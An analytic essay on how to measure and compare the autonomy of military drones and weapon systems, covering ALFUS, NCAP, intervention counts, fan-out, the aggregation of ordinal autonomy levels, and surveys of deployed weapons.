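The Board's own advice suggests that some of the capacity can be transferred. It urged the armed services to separate autonomy software from the vehicle so that they could upgrade existing aircraft and adapt them to new missions. Software that still works after such a transfer must retain some ability, though the Board also warned against treating autonomy as a "black box" that people can discuss separately from the vehicle and mission.

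### An engine on a test bench

An engine is useful only for a job, such as driving a pump or a lorry, but engineers can measure its power before anyone has chosen the job. They run it against a brake on a test bench and multiply its torque by its rotational speed. An engine that delivers 200 newton-metres at 3,000 revolutions per minute produces about 63 kilowatts. If someone later wants to lift three tonnes at two metres per second, they can calculate that this takes about 59 kilowatts, ignoring friction, so the engine is just powerful enough.

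Perhaps a machine's autonomy is a capacity, like an engine's power. Engineers could put the machine through standard trials of how well it senses, plans and recovers from faults, and combine the results into a measure of what it could do alone. The jammed drone would then resemble a lorry stuck in mud, whose engine is as powerful as before. The fact that nothing in the drone had changed would be evidence for a constant capacity, although it earlier seemed to show that autonomy is relative. The drone's situation had changed, but the full list of situations in which it could navigate alone was the same over the city as over the sea.

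The comparison with an engine is a good one, but it sets a high standard for measuring autonomy. Even a bench test depends partly on context, because an ordinary petrol engine loses power in thin mountain air. Engineers therefore state the temperature and pressure of the test and use known rules to correct for other conditions. Power also has a common unit, so a bench measurement means the same thing when the engine is driving a pump. Nobody has a comparable unit for autonomy, or a rule for converting a score from standard trials into performance in a city under electronic jamming.

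A further difficulty is that a machine's self-directedness depends on what people allow it to do. A bench test might measure its self-sufficiency, but no hardware test would reveal those permissions.

Three hypothetical drones show how far autonomy can be compared without a common unit. The example drone navigates by satellite positioning and motion sensors, the second only by comparing camera pictures with a stored map, and the third has the equipment of both. Each has to follow a 20-minute route alone.

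| Conditions | Example drone | Camera drone | Drone with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, clear satellite signals | Yes | No, because the sea has no landmarks | Yes |
| Open sea, jamming | Yes | No | Yes |
| City, clear satellite signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| City, jamming | No | Yes | Yes |

The drone with both kinds of equipment can do everything either of the others can, and more. Anyone can therefore call it the most autonomous navigator of the three across these conditions without deciding which condition matters most. To that extent, the idea of a general capacity makes sense.

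The other two drones cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a coastal force flies 70% of its routes in the conditions of the first row, 10% in the second, 15% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The example drone can fly 95% of these routes alone, and the camera drone 20%. For an army whose shares are 5%, 5%, 30% and 60%, the example drone can fly 40% alone and the camera drone 90%. The order reverses because the two customers fly in different mixes of conditions, and inspecting the drones cannot settle which customer to use as the standard.

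Antsaklis accepts that autonomy is always relative to goals and uncertainties but still offers a general formula, in which the level of autonomy, L, is a measure of the set of goals multiplied by a measure of the set of uncertainties. In another version, L is performance multiplied by robustness. The formula rightly ranks the drone with both kinds of equipment above the others. In less clear-cut cases, the ranking depends on how one measures the sets. With a simple count, a machine that achieves six goals under two kinds of uncertainty scores 12, the same as one that achieves three goals under four kinds. Someone still has to decide how much each goal counts, for example whether holding a height should count as much as identifying a lorry.

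Another way to reduce the dependence on context is to measure autonomy from a machine's observed behavior. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, points out that existing measures require knowledge of a system's goals and mission, which someone observing an unknown drone does not have. In the proposed method, the observer records the machine's actions as a sequence and looks up how a human would perform them. A formula then calculates the edit distance between the two sequences, which reflects how many changes it would take to turn one into the other. The result maps to a minimum level on a five-point scale, because observation cannot establish the most that a machine could do.

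The proposal is theoretical, and its lookup table makes the score depend on the task again. Pittman expects early tables to be application-specific, so a table for a turning car would not work for a drone. The score also rises as behaviour departs from the human pattern, so a machine that drove exactly like a person would get the lowest score even if nobody was controlling it.

### Machines that move between tasks

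Bradshaw and colleagues observed in 2013 that most machine capabilities were relative to fixed tasks and goals. This is less true of general-purpose AI models, which learn from a wide range of text, images or other data. The same model can plan a route, describe a photograph and summarise a report without anyone rebuilding it for each job.

This makes the comparison with engine power stronger than it was for governors and thermostats. If models that did well at one task also tended to do well at many unrelated ones, researchers could estimate a common factor from their scores, much as psychologists estimate general intelligence from a battery of tests. The factor would be useful if it predicted performance on tasks that weren't used to estimate it.

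It would still measure skill more than autonomy. A model may answer hard questions well but need a person to check its work at every step of a long job. The prediction would also be weakest in conditions least like the tests, and combat produces many such conditions. In the jammed city, a drone with a general-purpose model might detect that its position estimate was wrong and steer by landmarks instead. At night, with only a daylight camera, it could not see the landmarks, however capable the model was. General-purpose models therefore make a general capacity for autonomy more plausible in software, but the autonomy of the whole drone still depends on its sensors and surroundings.

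Despite these objections, an autonomy rating still needs to name a task and an environment. The claim that no general capacity exists goes too far, since machines have lasting features that explain their ratings, and one machine can match or beat another in every condition that matters. It is still unknown whether those features add up to a single quantity, but experiments could answer that. Until somebody finds a unit and a conversion rule, a commander who hears that a drone is "highly autonomous" should ask which tasks it can do alone and in which environments.

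## How can autonomy be scored for a given task and environment?

ALFUS, a framework NIST developed with the US armed forces and their contractors, is a detailed attempt to rate a machine together with its task and surroundings. Huang and the ALFUS working group published the scoring method in December 2007, after 17 workshops. Other researchers have since tried to rate machines before they have a mission, or have used records of what machines and operators did in tests.

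### The axes and metrics of ALFUS

Users of ALFUS rate a machine's independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. The ALFUS group observed that conventional ideas of autonomy consider only how much people have to interact with a machine. By that standard, a washing machine would rank very high, since nobody needs to touch it during a cycle. The group called the combined result of the three ratings "contextual autonomous capability" and used "level of autonomy" only for independence from people.

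| Axis | What the metrics cover | Examples of what an evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Subtasks and decisions, collaboration, planning, awareness of the situation | The number of subtasks; the share of the mission that the machine can do without a prepared plan |
| Environmental complexity | How few of the possible moves are right, how fast conditions change, how much the machine can recognise | Terrain, density of obstacles, weather, jamming, enemy fire, decoys |
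| Human independence | People's share of the time and planning, the kind of orders they give, who starts communication, workload | The operator's interaction time as a share of mission time |

Many of the environmental metrics are lists of conditions, but the group also proposed a general one, the solution ratio, which measures complexity as the number of moves open to the machine divided by the number that would serve the mission. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If a drone in a street can turn in eight directions and only two avoid a wall, the ratio is 4. If no move works, the complexity is infinite.

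The ratio does not measure how hard the right move is to carry out. A robot crossing a bridge may have a ratio of 1 whether the bridge is twice as wide as the robot or only 5% wider. Huang therefore adds a separate difficulty rating, which ranges from open space to a gap too narrow for the robot.

Some metrics on the human independence axis are percentages and others are ranks. For example, the kinds of orders a person gives are ranked from lowest to highest: moving individual actuators, setting a route, assigning tactical goals, and assigning the whole mission.

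### From a mission to a level

An evaluation team first chooses the metrics that apply and weights each one. It then breaks the mission into smaller and smaller subtasks until each is small enough to score. A full military breakdown can run from a division through a platoon and a single vehicle to the vehicle's skills and actuators. A simpler version has three layers: group tasks, vehicle tasks and skills.

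The team scores the lowest subtasks on every metric, combines the metric scores for each subtask, and then combines the subtask scores into a score for the task above. It repeats this until the whole mission has a score on each axis. Huang illustrates the arithmetic with a mission to reconnoitre a route, in which one subtask is moving to a position at a safe distance. This subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2:

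(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The calculation divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted mean divides by the total of the weights, here 2.2, and would give 7.1. Dividing by the number of metrics can produce scores above the scale's maximum of 10. With these weights, two perfect scores would come to 11. The group's interim rule avoids this problem. Until the group had better guidelines, evaluators could use only a weight of 1 for a relevant metric and 0 for an irrelevant one, and every subtask had a weight of 1.

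Evaluators can then compare the result on each axis with a reference table of levels from 0 to 10, condensed here.

| Level | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Missions for a team of teams, planned entirely in real time | Smallest margin for error, greatest risk and uncertainty | Almost no human interaction |
| 7–9 | Team missions with a high degree of real-time planning | Highly dynamic and adversarial | People set strategic goals and interact for 6–35% of the time |
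| 4–6 | Single-vehicle tasks with limited real-time planning | Dynamic but simple | People approve decisions and interact for 36–65% of the time |
| 1–3 | Tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple, with low risk | People decide and interact for 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | The simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

The group preferred to report the axes separately and generally thought that a single figure oversimplifies, but it described two ways to calculate one. Evaluators can take a weighted average of the axis scores, or they can give each axis 0 points for level 0, 1 point for levels 1 to 3, 2 points for levels 4 to 6 and 3 points for levels 7 to 9, then add the points. The second method produces levels from 0 to 9 and leaves 10 as an ultimate goal.

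### Scoring the example drone

Suppose the example drone has to find and attack a lorry in a valley where an enemy sometimes jams satellite signals. The mission lasts 200 minutes, and the evaluators divide it into five subtasks. They measure human independence by the share of the time the operator spends on the drone and the share of the plan the operator wrote in advance. A share of 10% scores 9, 20% scores 8, and so on. The evaluators average these two scores for each subtask and score the other two axes using their own judgement. All the weights are 1, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

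| Subtask | Minutes | Operator busy | Plan written by operator | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the valley | 60 | 10% | 30% | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Search | 60 | 60% | 40% | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Identify the lorry | 10 | 80% | 60% | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Attack | 10 | 90% | 90% | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Return | 60 | 10% | 30% | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average** | | 50% | 50% | **5** | **5** | **4** |

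The drone scores 5 for human independence, 5 for mission complexity and 4 for environmental complexity, for an average of 4.7. If the evaluators add points instead, it gets 2 on each axis and reaches level 6, so the choice of scoring method changes its level by more than one.

The same mission can also receive different levels on a single metric. Huang lets evaluators score a mission either by averaging its subtasks or by applying the metrics to the mission directly. Averaged across the five subtasks, the operator is busy 50% of the time, which falls in levels 4 to 6. Over the whole mission, the operator is busy for 65 of the 200 minutes, or 32.5%, which falls in levels 7 to 9. The subtask average is higher because it gives ten minutes of attacking the same weight as an hour of level flight.

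An overall score of 5 also hides the operator's near-total control of the attack, which scored 1. Huang's slide presentation, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, lists an alternative for the mission complexity axis, which is to take the lowest metric score. The user can then be sure that no metric falls below the stated level, but designers may have to spend heavily to raise every weak score. A third option in the slides groups the metrics under observe, orient, decide and act, adds the scores within each group, and takes the lowest of the four totals. If evaluators likewise took the lowest of the drone's subtask scores, its human independence would be 1. Whether either figure is a valid summary is part of a broader question about combining scores into one.

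### Difficulties the working group admitted

The group acknowledged that its axes for mission complexity and environmental complexity overlap, because every mission takes place in some environment. Trees in a vehicle's path, for example, could count towards either. The group considered merging the two axes but decided to keep them separate. It also could not settle whether human help changes a mission's complexity. Some members argued that people and machines break a job into different steps, and others that the job's requirements are the same whoever does it.

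Many of the metrics lacked usable scales. Evaluators were to rate the operator's workload as low, medium or high, but the group had not defined these levels. It wondered whether to measure workload by the number of screens, the number of mouse clicks or the share of time the operator could look away. The draft environmental scales were equally rough. Clay was a single soil category, although a light vehicle that easily crosses dry clay may be unable to move on it after heavy rain.

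Comparing different kinds of machines raised harder questions. The group asked whether a ground vehicle should lose points because it cannot fly, and whether a large vehicle should rank above a small one because it can cross wide ditches or below it because it cannot use narrow bridges. It also noted that better cameras and faster processors would raise the scores for mission and environment, and considered adding a fourth axis for equipment. It left open whether scores from different programmes are comparable.

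Equipment can also affect the score because, as Huang notes, evaluators may break the same task into different subtasks for machines with different capabilities. Two drones on the same mission could then have scores averaged over different subtasks, which would account for part of the gap between them.

To score a machine rather than a single mission, evaluators might average the scores of all its missions. They would first have to break down every mission in every environment where the machine must operate, which the group thought would take enormous effort. The group had also not studied how much a small change in the inputs would change the final score, which is troubling because most of the inputs are judgements.

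Better scales and agreed weights could fix some of these faults, and the group planned to work on both. Comparing unlike machines would still be difficult, because someone would have to choose which missions and environments to include.

### Does anyone still use ALFUS?

People first adopted ALFUS for its terminology. By the end of 2007, according to Huang, the documents and projects that had begun to use or cite its terms included two standards from ASTM International, a Pentagon safety guide and a programme for testing rescue robots. In January 2008, the ALFUS group became a committee on performance measures within SAE, another standards body. But in 2009 the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, the programme that had been the framework's main test case.

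Researchers still refer to ALFUS. Pittman (2024) names it as a scale onto which a new measure could be mapped. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, borrow from the structure of its levels but object that its metrics lack the quantitative meaning needed for mathematical analysis. They also describe a trial in which researchers applied ten frameworks, including ALFUS, to six unmanned aircraft. Only four frameworks could classify all six, and only one did so without ambiguity.

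These references show that the idea of the three axes has lasted, but not that any armed force still scores its vehicles by the full method. One might hesitate to use it because, as RoboticLab explains on its teaching page, ALFUS is a model for combining tests rather than a test in itself. RoboticLab also warns that without standard scoring scales, competing companies could reach different results through subjective judgement.

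### A score before the first mission

The Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP) scores a system's autonomy without considering its missions, which avoids the need to test every one. Durst, Gray and Trentini first proposed it for ground vehicles in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011) and extended it to unmanned systems generally in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (2013). NCAP uses results from component and developmental tests, covering each part of the machine's architecture, to produce a single number on a scale from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous.

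For the example drone, such tests might measure how fast its position estimate drifts without satellite signals, how quickly its software plans a detour and how often it labels a lorry correctly. Engineers could run these tests on a bench or a test range before any unit received the drone, and repeat them after a software update, which would be much cheaper than flying every mission again.

NCAP also separates autonomy from success. RoboticLab explains that a machine operating without human help has the same autonomy level whether it completes its mission or fails completely. This is a reasonable way to use the word, because a drone that crashes into a hillside may still have been flying itself. A buyer can assess separately how well it flies.

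But a commander cannot use the score to decide which machine to send. The drone has the same NCAP over open sea, where it can navigate alone, as in a jammed city, where it cannot. Two drones could also have equal scores because one has better motion sensors and the other a better camera, although only one suits a particular job. RoboticLab adds that the model does not quantify how mission performance would change if the operator gave the machine more or less autonomy.

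Durst and Gray, who invented the score without context, addressed this gap with colleagues in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (2014). The paper introduced a second measure, Mission Performance Potential, which predicts the best performance a machine could achieve on a given mission at a given level of autonomy. They calculated it for a drone that had to track a target and compared the prediction with field tests. The new measure does not assume that more autonomy means better performance, and it allows the same machine to do well on one mission and badly on another. A score without context can help engineers compare designs, but Durst and Gray included the mission when they wanted to predict results.

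### Counting interventions

Testers can also let a machine do its job and count how often a person has to take over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles uses such a measure, the disengagement rate, for automated cars. Companies also report the average distance or time between interventions.

The count is easy to collect and understand, but it depends heavily on where the machine operates. Suppose the example drone needs one intervention for every 50 hours over the sea and one for every half hour over cities. In its first year, it flies 100 hours over the sea and 10 over cities, and operators intervene 22 times, or once every five hours. In its second year, the same unmodified drone flies 200 hours over the sea and only one over a city, and operators intervene six times, or about once every 33 hours. The rate looks nearly seven times better because the drone spent a smaller share of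 its time over cities.

Gyagenda and Roth object that a company can improve its disengagement rate without improving its vehicle, by choosing easy routes, good weather or quiet times of day. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Separate rates for each environment would remove much of the problem, provided the tester, not the manufacturer, defines the environments.

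Separate rates would still depend on the operator. In experiments with mobile robots, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, found that users often stepped in before the robot had detected a problem, for example because they could see it was heading into a dead end. They also note that users who distrust a robot intervene much sooner. The rates can therefore understate a drone's autonomy when its operator is nervous, and overstate it when the operator is distracted and misses moments when the drone needs help. A useful log would separate interventions the machine requested from those the operator chose to make, and reviewers would add necessary interventions that nobody made.

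### Reliability and responsiveness

Gyagenda and Roth propose to measure how well the machine performs each capability that the task requires. For a car, these capabilities include controlling its position, heading and speed, detecting objects and planning a local path. Each capability receives two scores:

- **Reliability** is the variance of the error that the task allows, divided by the variance that testers measure. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread.
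- **Responsiveness** is the response time that the task allows, divided by the time that testers measure.

A machine scores 0 if it misses the requirement, 1 if it just meets it, and more than 1 if it exceeds it.

The environment affects the score through the requirements, which can be stricter in some places than in others. A machine that meets them everywhere has level 4, unconditional full autonomy. At level 3, a machine's autonomy depends on how responsive it must be in a given place; at level 2, on how reliable it must be; and at level 1, on both. Level 0 covers every machine that works under outside control or supervision.

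The level is accompanied by a degree of autonomy, which shows how far the machine exceeds the requirements. For n capabilities of equal importance, the formula is:

degree = n² / Σ [1 / (reliability × responsiveness)]

Suppose a task requires the example drone to hold its height and plan detours without supervision. The rules allow a standard deviation of 4 metres in height, and testers measure 2 metres, so reliability is 16 / 4 = 4. The drone responds in half the permitted time, so responsiveness is 2 and the product is 8. For detours, reliability is 2 and responsiveness is 1, which gives a product of 2. The degree of autonomy is 4 / (1/8 + 1/2) = 6.4, where 2 is the lowest passing score. Doubling the product for height to 16 would raise the degree only to about 7.1, while doubling the product for detours to 4 would raise it to about 10.7. The formula thus gives designers a reason to work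 on the weakest capability.

Gyagenda and Roth demonstrate the method with two hypothetical cars that drive on motorways and in built-up areas. Vehicle A keeps its heading to within 1 degree, which meets the motorway limit of 1.5 degrees but not the built-up limit of 0.5, so it has level 2. Vehicle B meets every requirement and has level 4. On motorways, however, A has a degree of autonomy of 27.5 and B has 23.5. B controls its position along the road far more precisely, but the formula limits how much one outstanding capability can raise the total, and A updates its controls 200 times a second to B's 160.

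This approach has advantages over counting interventions because testers can define failure in advance and an onboard computer can keep checking reliability during operation. But the sharp cut-off at 1 can exaggerate small differences. Against a limit of 4 metres, a drone whose height has a standard deviation of 4.1 metres would score 0, the same as a drone that could barely stay in the air.

The requirements can also distort the result. Gyagenda and Roth say that either a regulator or the manufacturer could set them, and they consider their measures resistant to Goodhart's law. But a manufacturer could quadruple its drone's reliability score without changing the drone, by relaxing the height limit from 4 metres to 8. The measures are therefore resistant only if someone independent sets the limits.

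The larger restriction for military use is that the method grades only full autonomy. The example drone could receive a high degree for flight control while the operator was not supervising it, but its missile release would always be at level 0 because a person has to perform it.

### Scoring a machine from outside

All these measures require access to the machine or to its designers' requirements. A force that meets an unknown drone has neither, so it can only use Pittman's measure, which counts the edits needed to make a machine's actions match a human's. Scores below 2 correspond to level 1, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5.

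If a human pilot would climb, turn left, level off and turn right, an observed drone might instead turn left before it climbs. If swapping two neighbouring actions counts as one edit, the drone scores 1 and has at least level 1. The algorithm records only actions that appear in the human table, so it would ignore a manoeuvre that no pilot would attempt, which is perhaps the best clue that no pilot is flying. Pittman also warns that the method is vulnerable to biased or hostile input. An enemy could presumably program a drone to fly like a person. For now, the method is better suited to research than to identifying drones in combat.

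### How many vehicles can one operator run?

Testers can also measure autonomy by how much of a person's attention a machine needs. Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user turns to something else. To measure it, testers can place the robot at a random spot, give it a random goal and time how long it makes adequate progress. They then measure or estimate the interaction time, which is how long the user needs to get the robot going again.

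From these two times, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can run effectively at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of an operator's attention, its fan-out is (12 + 3) / 3 = 5. Each drone takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so five drones fill all of it.

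The result applies only to a given task and environment, because a robot's neglect time falls as its surroundings get more difficult. If jamming over a city cut the drone's neglect time to 2 minutes, its fan-out would be (2 + 3) / 3, or about 1.7, and the operator could properly run only one drone. Fan-out also varies with the function. During an attack, when the operator has to guide every step, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to 1.

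A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also imagine a robot that can reason independently for long periods but needs its instructions in formal logic. If such a drone worked alone for 40 minutes but took 20 minutes to brief, its fan-out would be only 3. A better control panel could raise fan-out without any change to the drone.

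Real teams fall short of the calculated number for several reasons. Sometimes there is not enough work for every robot. If a search has only two targets, a third robot adds nothing. Robots may also get in each other's way when they start from the same corner or search a small area. In these cases the task limits the team, and the operator may have attention to spare.

The operator's memory also limits fan-out. Someone controlling five drones has to remember where each one is, what it was doing and which mode its controls are in, so interaction time rises with the number of drones. If recalling each drone's situation added a minute to the 3-minute interaction time, fan-out would fall from 5 to 4.

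One operator can handle five drones with a 15-minute cycle only if they need attention one at a time. When two need help together, one has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up. Drones that work together can also need attention because of what the others are doing. Crandall and Cummings (2007) excluded this complication from their measures for such teams by assuming that the robots performed independent tasks. That assumption would not hold for several drones attacking one convoy.

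Testers can measure fan-out directly instead of relying on the formula. One way is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving, which is realistic but needs many trials. The other is to give the user more robots than anyone could handle, then count at regular intervals how many are working effectively.

Measuring fan-out directly can also reveal effort that timing an operator's actions would miss. Most of the work of controlling a robot is mental, and an observer cannot easily tell whether an operator staring at a screen is planning a route or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore use their version of the equation to calculate interaction effort from the measured fan-out. If testers found that an operator could keep only four of the example drones busy, each with a neglect time of 12 minutes, the simple formula would put the true interaction time at 4 minutes,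 even if the operator's hands were on the controls for only 3.

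## Can the autonomy of subsystems be combined into one figure?

Fan-out rates a whole drone by a single quantity, the operator's attention. Levels of autonomy are harder to combine because, as the Defense Science Board objected, a drone performs several functions at once and the operator does a different share of the work in each. But a buyer comparing two drones often wants one number for each, and engineers can supply it by aggregation, which combines the ratings of several functions, subsystems or vehicles into one figure.

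### Two drones and five rules

Suppose engineers rate each function of two armed drones on a scale from 0, where the operator does all the work, to 10, where the machine does all of it and nobody can intervene. Much like the example drone, Drone A flies, navigates and searches with little help, but the operator has most of the control over identifying targets and releases the missile. Drone B needs much more help with flying and searching, but it can identify a vehicle and attack it unless the operator objects.

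| Function | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 9 | 5 |
| Navigation | 9 | 5 |
| Search | 8 | 5 |
| Target identification | 2 | 6 |
| Engagement | 1 | 7 |

The mean puts A slightly ahead. An engineer who thinks engagement matters most might give it a weight of 0.4 and each of the other functions 0.15:

A: 0.15 × (9 + 9 + 8 + 2) + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6

B: 0.15 × (5 + 5 + 5 + 6) + 0.4 × 7 = 5.95

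Other rules disagree just as plainly.

| Rule | Drone A | Drone B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.8 | 5.6 | A |
| Mean with engagement weighted 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.95 | B |
| Median (the middle score) | 8 | 5 | A |
| Lowest score | 1 | 5 | B |
| Highest score | 9 | 7 | A |

A small change in the weights reverses the first result. If engagement has weight w and the other four functions share the rest equally, A scores 7 − 6w and B scores 5.25 + 1.75w. The scores are equal when w is about 0.23, and B ranks first above that. An ordinary mean gives engagement a weight of 0.2, so someone who thinks it deserves slightly more than an equal share could rank B first.

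An unweighted mean also depends on how engineers divide a drone's functions, so it can change even when the drone doesn't. In Williams and Scharre's volume, Williams warns that a level on a scale with several dimensions depends strongly on how its designers have divided the functions. If the engineers replace engagement with two functions, aiming and release, and give each the old engagement score, A's mean falls to 5.0 and B's rises to 5.8. If they split flight control into holding height and holding speed instead, A's mean is 6.3 and B's is 5.5.

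### Why a mean of ranks has no fixed meaning

Even if people agreed on the functions and their weights, the scores would still be a problem because they are ranks. Williams says that nobody can compare the step from 1 to 2 on the early autonomy scales with the step from 7 to 8, and that level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3. A scale that gives only the order of its values is called ordinal. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the winner may beat the runner-up by a second and the runner-up may beat the next person by an hour.

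Because only the order carries information, engineers can replace the numbers with any others in the same order. Suppose they relabel 9 as 8 and 8 as 7.5. Every level still ranks above and below the same levels as before. B's mean stays at 5.6, but A's becomes

(8 + 8 + 7.5 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 5.3

and B is now ahead. The mean favours A under one set of labels and B under another that is equally good, so it cannot settle which drone is more autonomous.

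In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their values can be relabelled without losing information. He held that a statistic suits a scale only if its meaning survives such relabelling. Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, where equal steps are equal amounts, so a mean makes sense. An ordinal scale gives only the order of its values, so Stevens's rule permits the median but not the mean. He conceded that researchers often average ranks anyway and get useful results. A mean of autonomy levels might likewise predict something, such as how many operators a squadron needs, but someone would have to show that it does.

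The relabelling does not change which system ranks higher by median, lowest score or highest score. But these comparisons count a 5 for flight control as more autonomy than a 2 for identification, which makes sense only if the levels mean the same thing for every function. If each function has its own scale, engineers can relabel each scale separately, and only comparisons within a function are valid. A is ahead on three functions and B on two. Since neither matches or beats the other on all five, these comparisons cannot rank them overall.

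Adding scores is sound when they are amounts in a common unit, such as minutes of the operator's time. If trials showed that A's five functions took a total of 12 minutes of an operator's hour and B's took 20, A would leave the operator with more free time. That total is very little help in determining who decides to fire, since approving an attack may take two seconds.

Averaging subtask levels in ALFUS runs into the same difficulty with ranks, as does averaging levels across the phases of a mission.

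### Weights, a deciding function or a profile

Engineers who want to keep a weighted mean need to explain where the weights come from. An air force planning its crews could weight each function by the share of the operator's time it took in trials, while a safety board could weight each function by the harm an error in it would cause. The drone would then have two figures, which is reasonable because the air force and the board have different concerns. Engineers should state the purpose of each figure they report.

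Weighting the functions does not solve the problem with ranks. With engagement weighted at 0.4, B leads A by 5.95 to 4.6. But relabelling levels 5, 6 and 7 as 3, 4 and 5 keeps every level in order and puts A ahead by 4.6 to 3.95. Using a weighted mean therefore requires evidence about the size of the steps between levels as well as the importance of the functions.

Another remedy is to rank systems by their most consequential function and use the other scores only to break ties. For an armed drone that function is presumably engagement, so B is more autonomous because its score of 7 ranks above 1. This rule needs no numerical weights, and the ranking stays the same if the levels are renumbered in the same order. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) give some support to the idea behind it in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, where they argue that the nature of the tasks a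 machine completes alone matters most, and that autonomous navigation may raise few ethical, legal or strategic concerns while autonomous targeting raises more.

However, the rule ignores nearly everything else. A hand-flown hobby drone that drops a grenade when its pilot presses a button could also score 1 for engagement, which would give it the same rating as A despite the differences in their other functions. The choice of function also depends on the machine, since navigation is the function most likely to kill someone when an unarmed supply lorry drives through a crowd.

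Functions also affect one another. Roff and Moyes (2017) argue in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* that a person who simply presses a fire button when a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. If a drone scored 9 for identification and 1 for engagement, its operator might be doing little more than that. Yet the score for engagement, the deciding function, would still suggest almost complete human control.

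Engineers can also report an autonomy profile, a list or table that rates each function separately and gives no total. A's profile is 9-9-8-2-1 and B's is 5-5-5-6-7, so a reader can see that A leaves the attack to a person and B does not. Splitting engagement into aiming and release shifts a mean, but in a profile it adds an entry and leaves the others unchanged.

Profiles can become unwieldy. Williams describes 2003 work for NASA in which Proud, Hart and Mrozinski wrote eight levels for each of four stages (observe, orient, decide and act). That allows 4,096 combinations for a single function, and a drone with five functions would need 20 ratings. Williams objects that such scales leave it unclear what to do when the levels on different dimensions differ. This is a serious objection if somebody has to name one overall level. Otherwise the differences are useful information, though few buyers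 will want to compare 20 ratings for each of six drones.

### Two surveys of real weapons

Researchers who survey hundreds of weapons have a practical reason to condense their data. Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University and Oxford, compiled a database of deployed weapons made by the largest manufacturers in the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) puts the number of systems at 284, while the slides by Roff and Moyes give 256 "to date". The slides list 15 key variables, of which 14 are yes-or-no entries, such as whether a weapon can home in on a target or rank several targets. The other variable rates fire control from 0 to 4.

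Roff condensed most of these variables into three indices. Each is a weighted sum, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1.

| Index | Main capabilities covered |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, staying in an area, navigating, homing |
| Self-direction | Identifying, distinguishing, ranking and acquiring targets |
| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting and changing goals, learning |

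Conn reported that most "smart" weapons had high self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, were capable of self-determination. A single overall index could have hidden this pattern, because a weapon with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has the same mean, 0.6, as a weapon with 0.6 on all three.

Each index can still give the same score to very different weapons. Roff and Moyes do not give the weights in their slides. If the five components of self-determination had equal weights, a weapon that could decide to engage but do nothing else on the list would score 0.2. So would a weapon that could only share information automatically, even though a person would make every decision to fire it. The yes-or-no coding also gives points to fairly ordinary weapons. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* illustrated the survey with the homing missile, a decades-old weapon that a person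 aims and decides to launch. Roff and Moyes meant the scores to show trends and relative differences, which is a reasonable use for a rough index, but a high or low score would be weak evidence about any particular weapon.

Boulanin and Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted functions instead of building an index. By April 2017 their dataset had 381 military systems deployed or under development in 12 countries: 175 armed, 195 unarmed and 11 whose status was unclear. They sorted autonomous functions into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working with other systems) and health management (monitoring the machine's own condition). Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 (82%) could direct some of their own movement. At least 154 systems used autonomy to support some part of targeting.

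The 154 systems in this category range from software that helps to identify or track a target to weapons that can fire by themselves, so not all of them could choose and attack targets alone. Most of the systems credited with autonomous navigation only followed a series of coordinates that a person had entered. A few newer ones, such as the American MQ-4C Triton surveillance aircraft, could plan a route within limits set by a person. The SIPRI counts separate the functions but do not show the degree of autonomy within each.

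The two surveys also differed in scope. Boulanin and Verbruggen left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because collecting the data would have required a separate study. They graded the reliability of their entries because manufacturers and armed forces published few details. Neither total is a count of the world's autonomous weapons, even for 2017.

A newer catalogue is narrower and more detailed. Bode (2023) and a co-author documented automation and autonomy in 24 loitering munitions, weapons such as the Harpy that can wait over an area before attacking. They recorded each weapon's technical details, development history and use. With so few weapons, a reader can compare them function by function without an index.

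Some changes would not show up in function scores. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, describes weapons with autonomous functions that operate over larger areas and for longer than before. A weapon that searches 5 square kilometres for ten minutes could have the same engagement score as one that searches 500 square kilometres for six hours, so a useful profile has to state the area and duration beside the rating.

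### Swarms and mixed teams

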